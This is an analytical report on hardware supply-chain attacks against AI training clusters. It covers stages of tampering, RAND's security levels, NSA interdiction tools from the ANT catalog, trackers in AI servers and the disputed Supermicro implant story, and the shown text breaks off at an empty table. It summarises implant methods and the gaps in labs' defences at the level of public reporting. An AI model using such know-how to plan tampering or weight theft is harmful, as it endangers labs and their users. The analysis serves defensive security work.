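# Testing AI Labs Against Tampered Hardware: Interdiction, Implants and the Limits of Assurance

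## AI training clusters and the stages at which they can be tampered with

In a hardware supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a machine, a component or its low-level software while a supplier still has it, or later through an update or repair. Intelligence services like the method because the buyer itself brings the altered machine past its own guards and firewalls. Companies that train the largest AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are plausible targets because they depend on enormous numbers of machines built mostly by other firms, and because a trained model is a file that a thief could copy.

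### Why a state would bother

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who steals the weights and also has the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights by the American research organization of that name, the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and can perhaps be inferred from them. The report also shows how much less it costs to run a model than to train one. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the large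 difference in cost remains.

RAND deliberately limited that report to theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, also covers sabotage. It is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI labs to be able to reach RAND's highest level of protection by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on whatever takes years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware procurement. Its main scenario is a lab close to automating its own AI research. A rival state would gain by acquiring such a system or by stopping someone else from having one. A saboteur might want a training run to fail, or to finish with slightly worse results that nobody can explain.

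### What a cluster contains

A training cluster consists of thousands of servers, with network links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Most of the arithmetic is done by accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A common server design holds eight of them. Stacks of fast memory in the same package as each accelerator hold its share of the weights during training. The weights must be unencrypted at the moment of calculation, which is why Thiergart and colleagues single out the computing cores as a target for physical attack. Each server also has one or two ordinary processors, called host processors, which run the operating system, fetch training data from storage drives and hand out the work.

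The network is a second set of devices, and all data that moves between servers goes through it. Network cards connect each server to the rest. Some of these cards, called data processing units, have their own processor and operating system, and cloud providers use them to run storage and security functions out of the customer's reach. Switches route the traffic, and small optical modules at the cable ends convert electrical signals to light and back.

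The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board with its own processor, memory and usually its own network connection. It lets an administrator remotely switch the server on and off, monitor its temperatures, reinstall its operating system and often replace the firmware on other parts. It keeps running when the main processor is off. Anyone who controls the BMC therefore controls much of the server from below the operating system, and security software on the host has little chance of detecting this.

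Power supplies, cooling pumps and air handling also have controllers, which get less attention than they should. RAND gives the example of the American retailer Target, where attackers got in through the heating and air-conditioning system and obtained the financial data of 110 million customers.

Nearly every device above runs firmware, low-level software that is stored on the device and runs before or beneath the operating system. Most also need a driver, a program the operating system uses to control the device. So a single AI server contains dozens of small computers running code from many companies, and the lab that trains models on the server wrote almost none of it.

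### Interdiction, implants and hardware Trojans

An implant is hardware or firmware that someone has added or altered to give an outsider access to a machine. It could be an extra component on a circuit board or modified code on the BMC. A hardware Trojan is an implant in a chip's own circuitry, added during design or manufacture.

Interdiction is one way to deliver an implant: intercepting goods between maker and buyer, altering them and sending them on, as leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) documents describe. Most routes for an implant involve no interception. A hardware Trojan, for instance, arrives inside the genuine product from the genuine factory, with its packaging and paperwork in order.

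Counterfeits are a different problem. A counterfeit part is not what its label claims, such as a used chip that a dealer has cleaned up and sold as new. Counterfeiters usually want money, and their parts usually fail early, although a counterfeit could also carry an implant. Hardware can also have accidental flaws. RAND cites firmware vulnerabilities that put millions of data-center servers at risk and came to light through a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte. An attacker who learns of such a flaw before defenders do may gain everything an implant would have given him. A careful attacker could also disguise an implant as a programmer's mistake, so examining the device alone will often not show whether a flaw was deliberate.

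### One server from design to disposal

Consider an eight-accelerator server on its way to an AI lab.

**Design.** Engineers at the chip company describe the circuits in code. They use design software from outside vendors and often license finished blocks of circuitry from other firms. An insider at any of these companies, or an intruder in their networks, could add unauthorized circuitry. Firmware development also starts at this stage, and the same people can alter the firmware far more easily than the circuitry.

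**Chip fabrication.** A foundry, most likely in Taiwan for the most advanced chips, turns the design into silicon, and other plants test the chips and package them with memory. Staff there could in principle change the chip's physical pattern. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who does this can install backdoors "that bypass all other security mechanisms." That seems right for protections on the chip itself, but it overstates the threat to protections elsewhere, such as a physical limit on how much data can leave the building, which their draft relies on.

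**Board assembly.** Factories solder the chips and hundreds of small components onto circuit boards and write the first firmware into memory chips. Many of these factories belong to contract manufacturers, which design or assemble servers that other companies sell under their own names. Someone on the assembly line, or a component supplier, could add or swap a part or load altered firmware.

**Integration.** The server maker fits boards, drives, network cards and power supplies from a dozen suppliers into a chassis, often fills whole racks, and then tests and configures the result. An attacker at this stage could swap a card for an altered one of the same model.

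**Shipping.** Interdiction happens while the finished goods are in the hands of freight companies, customs officers and warehouse staff. The interceptor has the complete machine and can read the buyer's name off the paperwork, but has to work quickly and leave the packaging looking undisturbed. AI servers now often travel as full racks that weigh more than a ton, which are presumably harder to divert unnoticed than a router in a cardboard box.

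**Installation.** The data center's technicians, the vendor's engineers and cabling contractors all handle the machines. Any of them could attach a device or leave a management port open with its factory password. Many labs rent their computing from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers, in which case the people installing the machines don't work for the lab.

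A server receives firmware and driver updates from its vendors throughout its life. An attacker who tampers with an update needs no physical access to the hardware, and one altered update can reach every machine that runs the product. RAND cites the compromise of the software company SolarWinds, which affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and other US government departments.

**Repair.** In a cluster of this size, something is always broken. Staff replace failed parts, usually under time pressure and sometimes with refurbished parts whose history is unknown. RAND describes how an attacker might exploit this pressure by disrupting a critical service and waiting for staff to connect outside debugging equipment to a system that was supposed to stay isolated. RAND's remedy at its highest security level is to leave the system down, which most companies would find very hard to do. Cleaners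 and maintenance crews are also a risk at this stage, since RAND counts any service with access to the room as a possible way in.

**Disposal.** Old drives and boards may still hold data, passwords or encryption keys. RAND calls unwiped storage an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. At this stage, the attacker steals information rather than tampering with the hardware.

The stages differ in how precisely an attacker can target a particular buyer. A Trojan in a mass-produced accelerator goes to every customer, which also increases the number of people who might discover it. An altered rack goes to one buyer. Tampering at the foundry can also target one company if it orders a custom chip for its own data centers, because the foundry knows where the chips will end up.

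### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of AI lab security borrows its scale from RAND's 2024 report, which rests partly on interviews with 32 experts. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity," OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection that would probably stop each class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also does everything that SL1 to SL3 require. For hardware and suppliers the demands rise like this:

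| Level | Attacker it should stop | What RAND adds on hardware and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Check a software product's reputation before adopting it |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Have the security team review all new vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, malicious employees | Buy servers and other devices only from reviewed companies, and avoid those facing allegations of espionage |
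| SL4 | OC4: routine operations of leading state services, which can mount over 100 a year | Audit the source code of all hardware and validate it as secure; verify every device before it joins the network |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Build hardware in-house or take it only from providers that a highly reliable source vets continuously; formally verify key components |

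Thiergart and colleagues say an OC5 operation involves about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work on it for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The requirements in the SL4 row are harder to meet than they may seem. A lab cannot audit source code that its vendors won't share, and RAND names network cards and GPUs as "a particularly large gap." At SL5, the reliable source RAND has in mind is the national security community, which might supply a short list of trusted providers that a private company couldn't produce by spending more. Formal verification can mathematically prove that a design meets its specification, but not that the factory built that design. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and it says all its levels are meant for rough calibration, not as a standard to certify against.

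RAND also lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Supply-chain attacks are one category with three entries: the services and equipment a lab uses, outside code in its codebase, and vendors with access to its information. A separate AI-specific entry covers deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, including GPU hardware. None of the 38 specifically covers interception in transit, so interdiction has to be counted under services and equipment. RAND gives ten examples for that entry, and most of them concern software, stolen keys or breached service providers. Only one is a firm case of a state altering the equipment itself, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and weakened its products. RAND reports two more, both about China, as allegations.

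The experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, and across all categories they agreed less about state attackers than about criminals. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the belief that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. If they are right, a count of known cases understates the danger. The warning is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it.

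RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2024 security levels, renames them WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight security level") and adds a parallel scale for protecting research ideas. It lists supply-chain verification among the things a lab should start planning now if it expects ever to need the top levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sketches SL5 facilities for running trained models, with circuits reduced to the minimum. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software, so a research team that changes its code every day could hardly train models there.

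### Three questions about one cluster

Someone who asks whether a lab is safe from tampered hardware may be asking any of three things, and the answers can come apart.

A lab can confirm that its cluster contains an implant by finding one, but ruling out implants would require confidence about every chip and every piece of firmware in the cluster, including parts whose design the lab has never seen.

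Whether a lab would notice an implant depends on its inspections, monitoring and staff, so a lab can be unable to detect implants even if its cluster contains none. It also depends on the type of implant. A lab might well spot an extra component on a board but have no means of spotting a Trojan inside an accelerator.

Whether an unnoticed implant could do harm depends more on the rest of the system than on the implant. RAND wants labs at the higher security levels to maintain several independent layers of defense (four at SL4, eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. To guard against theft, Thiergart and colleagues similarly want a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, low enough that copying the model out would take impractically long even if nobody detected the attempt. That works only while the weights are much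 larger than the output the lab legitimately needs to send. It also does nothing against sabotage, since an implant can corrupt a training run without sending anything out.

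## Documented state interception of hardware in transit

Interdiction is the best publicly documented way of getting an implant into a machine, and nearly all of the documentation concerns the NSA. Between 2013 and 2015, journalists published internal NSA files that described the tools and the practice. More recent evidence comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters about tracking devices inside AI servers, and from an Israeli official, who admitted his government's part in the exploding pagers of 2024.

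### The NSA's ANT catalog

In December 2013 the German news magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of a classified NSA product catalog from 2008 and 2009. An NSA division called ANT offered the products to Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit. The pages give code names, descriptions and usually prices, which range from free for much of the software to $250,000 for a portable phone network. *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the magazine's summary, which said that ANT had got into products from nearly all the major makers of security equipment, including Cisco and its Chinese competitor Huawei, and into Dell's computers.

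Many of the items are for phones or for eavesdropping by radar. These are the ones closest to what a data center contains:

| Code name | What it alters | Does someone have to touch the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| GODSURGE, with FLUXBABBITT | Dell PowerEdge servers, through a device added to the board | Yes, during interdiction |
| IRONCHEF | The BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer | Yes, on the usual reading of "through interdiction" |
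| FIREWALK | A network socket that looks like an ordinary one | Yes |
| DEITYBOUNCE | The BIOS and disk controller of Dell PowerEdge servers | Not necessarily, since it adds no part |
| IRATEMONK | Firmware of Maxtor, Samsung, Seagate and Western Digital hard drives | Not necessarily |
| JETPLOW | Firmware of Cisco firewalls | Not necessarily |
| HEADWATER | The start-up memory of Huawei routers | No, operators sent it over the internet |

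GODSURGE is the clearest case of a tool that depends on interdiction. NSA staff added a small piece of hardware, FLUXBABBITT, to an intercepted server, where it reached the processor through a connection that engineers use for testing. GODSURGE, which was priced at $500, used that connection to install a software implant whenever the server started. Wiping the disks and reinstalling the operating system would not have got rid of the implant.

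If the target's staff removed the NSA's spying software, operators could use IRONCHEF to regain access to the machine, find out why the software was gone and reinstall it remotely. The catalog listed IRONCHEF as "Ready for Immediate Delivery." Schneier (2014), in *IRONCHEF*, wrote that the phrase "through interdiction" presumably meant the NSA had to intercept the computer in transit.

NSA operators could install HEADWATER without intercepting the router. According to the catalog entry reprinted in *HEADWATER* (Schneier, 2014), they transferred it over the internet, installed it with the router's own upgrade command and waited for a restart. The catalog is therefore evidence of a large toolkit, but only a few of its pages are evidence of interdiction. An agency that can already reach a machine remotely has little reason to intercept it in transit. Interdiction is presumably for machines it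 cannot reach that way, such as a well-defended AI cluster.

Nobody has publicly identified who leaked the catalog. James Bamford, a writer on US intelligence who had full access to the files leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, searched them for references to the catalog and found none, though many people had assumed Snowden was the source. The NSA declined to comment on the catalog. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released what it said were stolen NSA hacking tools, and the security researcher Matt Suiche pointed out that their names matched names in the catalog. The match is some corroboration, but by then a forger could have copied the names from Der Spiegel. The catalog is very probably genuine, but no official has confirmed it.

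Nothing in the ANT catalog shows that the vendors took part. Dell and Apple denied working with the NSA on such tools, and it is hard to imagine Huawei helping. If ANT could do all this without the makers' cooperation, even a supplier's sincere promise that it never helps spies gives an AI lab very little assurance about the state of the machines it receives.

From 2014, hobbyists and researchers led by Michael Ossmann rebuilt versions of the tools, including one modeled on GODSURGE, from commonly available parts. Other countries' services could have done the same.

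### The 2010 newsletter

A catalog entry shows that a tool was on offer, but it doesn't show whether anyone used it on a real shipment. The evidence of actual use comes from an internal NSA newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), written by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development department. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014 in his book on the Snowden files.

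According to the department head, the agency intercepts shipments of servers, routers and other network devices to its targets and redirects them to a secret location. There, TAO employees carefully open the packages and install "beacon implants," which later contact the NSA over the target's own network. They then repackage the devices and send them on to the original destination. Other US intelligence agencies help. The department head ranked these operations among TAO's most productive "because they pre-position access points into hard target networks around the world."

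Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) reported the practice five months before Greenwald's book. In a passage reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), an American news site, the magazine said that agents sometimes load malware onto the device and sometimes install hardware. A technician who opens the case and compares the board with a photograph would find only the added hardware, so detecting the malware requires a different method.

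Greenwald's account in *How the NSA Tampers with US-Made Internet Routers* (2014) is a little stronger than the document. He wrote that the NSA "routinely" receives or intercepts exported equipment and repackages it "with a factory seal," but neither phrase is in the newsletter text. This matters to anyone who relies on tamper-evident seals, because the document establishes only that the NSA repacked the goods, not whether it could reproduce a manufacturer's seal. The text also names no vendor. The link to Cisco comes from the accompanying photographs, which TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export* described as showing NSA employees opening a Cisco-branded carton.

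In one example from the newsletter, a beacon stayed silent for several months, then called back to the NSA, and operators used the connection to break further into the device and survey the network. In January 2015 Der Spiegel published a fuller version, which Schneier (2015) quoted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. According to this version, the devices were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for its internet backbone. The NSA then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network, which it had never accessed before, used the same backbone. The newsletter's writer called this "a real coup." The published passage doesn't name the device's manufacturer.

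Two details of the Syrian case apply to AI clusters. The beacon had to use the victim's network to reach the NSA, so someone monitoring outgoing traffic could have noticed it if they were still monitoring after months without a signal. The device also gave the NSA more than it had planned for because several systems shared the equipment, as they do a switch or a management network in a training cluster.

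The newsletter is stronger evidence than the catalog because it has a known origin, a date, photographs and a specific victim. But it is a leaked document, not an admission, and its author was celebrating successes in front of colleagues. It doesn't include the number of shipments intercepted or any information about failed operations.

### What Cisco said and did

On 13 May 2014, the day Greenwald's book came out, Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, responded on the company blog in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*. He wrote that because Cisco complies with US export law, it should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. He added that Cisco does not work with any government to weaken its products. Two days later, chief executive John Chambers wrote to President Obama to ask for new "rules of the road" (Scuiletti 2014, *Cisco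 CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance as a matter of 'trust'*).

Cisco's brief technical response, *Customer Recommendations*, first issued on 16 May, concluded that the published material contained no information about specific Cisco products, interdiction or implant techniques, or new vulnerabilities. It advised customers to harden their networks and to watch for unexpected traffic, logins and commands. The advice was sensible, but without details of the implants, Cisco could not tell its customers what a tampered unit looked like, even though it had made the equipment in the photographs.

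Ten months later John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, told a conference in Melbourne that the company would ship equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. Some customers drove to the distributor to collect their equipment. According to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), Cisco had also searched its routers for spy chips. It found none, which Stewart attributed to not knowing what the NSA's devices might look like. He said nothing could guarantee protection against the agency.

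Decoy addresses work against an interceptor who picks out parcels by the name on the label, because the interceptor would then, as Stewart put it, "have to target all of them." They do nothing against someone who can read the vendor's order records or who alters the product before it leaves the factory. They would also be of little use to a large AI lab, because an order for thousands of accelerators going to a site with its own power substation is hard to disguise as someone else's. Collecting the hardware in person or sending guards with it suits a lab better, although that protects the hardware only in transit.

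### Trackers in AI servers

The public case closest to AI hardware involves location trackers. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) reported that US authorities had secretly placed them in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be smuggled to China in breach of US export controls. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic. Five others in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips.

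The sources said the trackers were usually hidden in the packaging. Two of them described a 2024 case in which a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources did not know who had installed the devices or where on the route. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities use trackers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. Super Micro, Nvidia and the Federal Bureau of Investigation declined to comment.

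The claim about trackers in AI servers rests on several anonymous sources with different positions in the trade. Court papers support parts of it. A court decision that Reuters reviewed records an earlier use of the practice in 1985, when the US Customs Service, with a search warrant, intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it. An affidavit in a 2025 smuggling prosecution describes one conspirator telling another to look carefully for trackers on Quanta servers with Nvidia H200 chips. The affidavit is good evidence that smugglers expected trackers, but it doesn't show that those servers had any.

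A tracker transmits a server's location. It needs no connection to the server's processor, memory or network, so it can't read weights or corrupt a training run, as an implant might. The trackers were used to enforce the law against suspected smugglers, sometimes with a judge's warrant and sometimes with the manufacturer's consent. But if the 2024 account is right, someone working for a state, or with its permission, opened the case of a finished AI server, and the server then continued on its way. Installing an implant would require the same physical access.

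The smugglers also found some of the trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspect diverted servers for them, and another person had seen images and videos of resellers removing them. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone, so finding them is weak evidence that the same search would find altered firmware or a part that looks like those around it.

A month before the Reuters report, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips, which Nvidia strongly denied. Trackers taped into packaging are not evidence of such backdoors. But the White House and both houses of Congress have proposed that American chip firms build location verification into the chips, which would be harder for a buyer to remove than a taped-in tracker.

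### The pager attack

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. The group's hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. That November a spokesman for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation. This official admission is the strongest kind of evidence for any case in this section. Details of the method come mostly from unnamed officials and from two former Israeli agents who appeared in disguise on American television.

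By those accounts, Israeli intelligence had explosives built into the batteries and sold the finished pagers to Hezbollah through intermediaries, so this wasn't interdiction in the strict sense. The Taiwanese company whose brand the pagers carried said it had only licensed its name to a firm in Budapest. Guarding the delivery from seller to warehouse would not have protected the buyer, because the seller was the attacker.

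Hezbollah turned to pagers largely because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. People familiar with the group's security told reporters that it had put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. A wary buyer can therefore miss a well-made alteration across thousands of units, even after months of use, though Hezbollah was looking for explosives and presumably had nothing like a chip company's laboratory.

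The explosive payload also differs from an espionage implant because it sends no data back. The equivalent attack on an AI company would be sabotage, such as a component that fails on command. Unlike a successful data theft, which may never become public, a destructive attack becomes public as soon as it succeeds.

### Why the true number is unknown

The public record does not indicate what share of interdiction operations come to light, so the total cannot be estimated from the known cases. If ten operations were known, the total would be about twenty if half came to light, but about ten thousand if only one in a thousand did. The number of known operations is also uncertain, since the newsletter mentions shipments in the plural but describes only one.

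The public learned of the NSA's interdictions from leaked files. Syria's telephone company didn't announce that it had found a beacon, and Cisco searched and found nothing. An intelligence service that has had no such leak will have no known cases, however many shipments it has opened. In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee urged American companies to avoid Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, and, according to Greenwald, acknowledged that it had no evidence of implants in their products. That lack of evidence is a poor guide to whether China intercepts hardware. Bloomberg's disputed 2018 allegation of Chinese implants on Supermicro server boards would be a known case of Chinese tampering if it were true.

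The leaked catalog and newsletter are also old, dating from 2008 to 2010, and Der Spiegel thought the catalog was far from complete. A victim that finds an implant today has reasons not to disclose it, such as keeping its customers, protecting its share price and studying the intruder. Other victims may mistake altered firmware for an ordinary bug, or return the faulty unit to the vendor and never learn what was wrong with it.

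The known cases are therefore a minimum, but the true number is not necessarily huge. Interdiction is done by hand, one shipment at a time, so it is probably much rarer than remote hacking and reserved for targets that justify the effort.

At least one state had a working system for intercepting servers and routers by 2010 and used it against a foreign telecommunications company. Israel has since shown that a state can supply thousands of altered devices to a wary customer, and the Reuters report suggests that AI servers can be physically reached in transit. None of these cases targeted an AI lab, and none shows that a lab has received an altered machine. A lab can estimate its risk better by asking who could have handled its machines and who would want its weights than by counting incidents.

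## What would prove a hardware implant

Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known allegation about tampered servers in October 2018. The companies it named denied it the same day, and neither side has backed down. The allegation doesn't count among the known cases because nobody has publicly shown a tampered server. In 2025 China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips, also without showing evidence. An AI lab that suspects an implant, or wants to rule one out, will need better evidence than either dispute has produced.

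### Bloomberg's 2018 account

The story concerned Supermicro, a server maker in San Jose, California, that had many of its boards made in China. As Fleishman (2018) summarized it in *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*, the Chinese military had designed a small chip and had it added to the boards through secret design changes at the factory. The chip could allegedly subvert a server's operating system, contact computers under Chinese control and send them data such as encryption keys.

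According to Bloomberg, Amazon discovered the chip while considering buying Elemental, a firm whose video-compression servers used Supermicro boards. Outside specialists hired by Amazon examined the servers and found what the story, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018), called "a tiny microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice." MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* reports that Apple supposedly found the chips around May 2015, after odd network activity and firmware problems. Two senior insiders claimed that Apple told the FBI but shared its findings with few people. Bloomberg thought more than two dozen other companies had affected servers, but it knew of no stolen customer data.

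The reporters worked on the story for over a year and conducted more than 100 interviews. Bloomberg said that 17 anonymous people, including officials and company insiders, had "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks." That wording leaves open how many had confirmed the chip itself and whether any had held one.

Bloomberg quoted Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist, by name, but only on how such an attack might work in general. He later said on a podcast that the scenario "didn't make sense" and that parts of Bloomberg's account seemed to come from his own theoretical explanations. The reporters may have taken a hypothetical from an expert, put it to people who half-remembered some real incident, and heard them agree, but nobody outside Bloomberg can tell whether that happened.

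### The denials

Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server and had never had contact with the FBI about such an incident. It also said that its subsidiary Topsy had about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, and that Siri had never run on Supermicro servers. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused its story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded that the infection was accidental.

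Four days later George Stathakopoulos, Apple's head of information security, repeated the denial to the leaders of two congressional committees. He wrote in Apple's letter (2018) that some of Bloomberg's assertions rested on a single anonymous source. He also argued that Apple's security tools continuously scan for the kind of outbound connections the alleged chips would have made, and had found nothing. This is decent evidence against a chip that connects out often, but weaker evidence against one that waits, as the NSA's beacon in Syria did for months.

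Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, disputed the audit behind the Amazon half of the story. In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*, he wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that it identified no modified chips, and that Bloomberg admitted never having seen it. Bloomberg had refused to share details of any other report.

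Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had ever told it of one. Two weeks later, its executives wrote to customers that adding a working component unnoticed would be "practically impossible" because no contractor sees the complete board design (Supermicro, 2018). That goes too far, since a state service could steal the design files or work out the circuit from a finished board. The NSA's catalog offered an added device for Dell servers, although Dell denied helping. The executives were more reasonable in asking customers to appreciate "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen." Apple's investigators had the same problem. "We were given nothing. No hardware. No chips. No emails," one of its security engineers told BuzzFeed News, as reprinted by Gizmodo.

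Two days after the story, the US Department of Homeland Security said that, like Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms' China hack denials* (2018), but neither agency claimed to have examined a server.

Rob Joyce, the NSA's senior adviser on cybersecurity strategy, went further, telling a conference that month, "I don't see it." He added that industry was "losing their minds" and "nobody's found anything." Joyce had earlier run TAO, the NSA unit that intercepted servers, so he knew what such an operation looks like. He also pointed out that the companies would "suffer a world of hurt" if regulators found they had lied. In December, according to Business Insider, he still had not seen any supporting evidence.

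### Supermicro's audit

On 11 December 2018 Supermicro told customers that an investigations firm it had hired in October had examined a "representative sample" of its boards and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" (Supermicro, 2018). The sample covered the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer models. An unnamed person told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co. According to Menn (2018), the firm also examined software and design files and found no unauthorized components or outgoing signals.

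The audit is real evidence, and Bloomberg had nothing comparable. But Supermicro paid for it, and Fleishman (2018) noted in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* that the company released neither the auditing firm's name nor its report, although customers could ask for some details. It is also unclear where the tested boards came from. Menn's source spoke of "versions" sold to Apple and Amazon, which may mean the same models rather than boards from their data centers.

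That difference matters if the attacker altered only some boards. If one board in every thousand of a given model had been altered and the auditors tested 100 at random, they would have had about a 90% chance of missing every altered board (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If half the boards had been altered, they would almost certainly have found one. So the audit is good evidence against tampering with a whole product line but poor evidence against tampering with one customer's order. The search of the design files could also have missed tampering, because a change made secretly at the factory would not appear in Supermicro's own files.

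### Appleboum's network socket

Five days after its first story, Bloomberg named a witness in *New evidence of Chinese tampering with Supermicro hardware*. Yossi Appleboum, a veteran of Israeli army intelligence, ran Sepio Systems, a Maryland hardware security firm that a large American telecommunications company had hired to scan its data centers. He said that unusual communications from a Supermicro server had led to a physical inspection, which revealed an implant in the socket for the network cable, and that the company removed it in August 2018. A nondisclosure agreement kept him from naming the client. He gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, but the public has not seen the implant.

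He objected to how Bloomberg used his account. In ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, he said that he had found similar manipulation in several big American brands, including network switches, and that he thought Supermicro was innocent. He guessed that most tampering happens after manufacture, when it is easier to do and harder to trace. He mentioned an investigation outside the United States in which a man had taken money to swap boxes during shipment.

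Appleboum sells protection against this threat, so he had a commercial interest in the story, but he also had a reputation to lose. Even if his claim is true, it does little to support Bloomberg's original story about Apple and Amazon, because it concerns a different component, company and year.

### Bloomberg's 2021 follow-up

In February 2021 the same reporters published a longer history, only part of which was about added hardware. They wrote that the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and monitored the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers under warrants. They also reported that the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010, and that Intel had suffered a breach in 2014. Bloomberg described the Pentagon's problem as code hidden in the chips that start the machine, which would make it altered firmware, although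 the trade publication DCD attributed it to secret chips. Bloomberg traced Intel's breach to a supplier's update site.

Bloomberg's follow-up had better witnesses than its original story. It cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, and some technology executives spoke about warnings they had received from the government. One, who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft, said the US Air Force had told him in a briefing about a chip that "was architected onto the final device," but he had not examined it himself. *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, who complained of "third- and fourth-hand sourcing." Hackett also noticed that the new story mentioned Apple and Amazon only to report that they had asked for a retraction.

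Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said nobody had ever contacted it about the supposed investigations. It also quoted the NSA as saying it "cannot confirm that this incident—or the subsequent response actions described—ever occurred." An agency might say that about an event that never happened or about one it isn't free to discuss.

At least one prominent skeptic seems to have changed his mind. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) wrote that the original account was plausible but probably not real, because otherwise a photograph of the chip would already have come out. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), he described the attack as a fact that the US government had tried to keep secret.

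### China's accusation against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls. About two weeks earlier, the US government had agreed to let sales resume. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, and it pointed to calls in Congress for such features. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

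Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also covered kill switches and spyware. He argued that a hidden off switch would help hackers, and distinguished it from optional software that a customer chooses to install. A few days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television claimed that the H20 could be shut down through a hardware backdoor, and Chinese authorities discouraged the country's companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data-center operators and repeated that its chips contained no hidden tracking.

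The regulator presented no test results or captured traffic with its accusation. It also cited a bill that would require location checks in future chips, which is not evidence that the H20 contains any. Nvidia now faced the same problem as Supermicro, because no document it submitted could show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained nothing unwanted.

### A ladder of evidence

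The kinds of evidence for a hardware implant can be ranked so that each removes some of the doubts left by the one before. Both accusations rested on evidence near the bottom of that ranking.

| Evidence | What it adds | Chips at Apple and Amazon | Appleboum's network socket | Nvidia's H20 |
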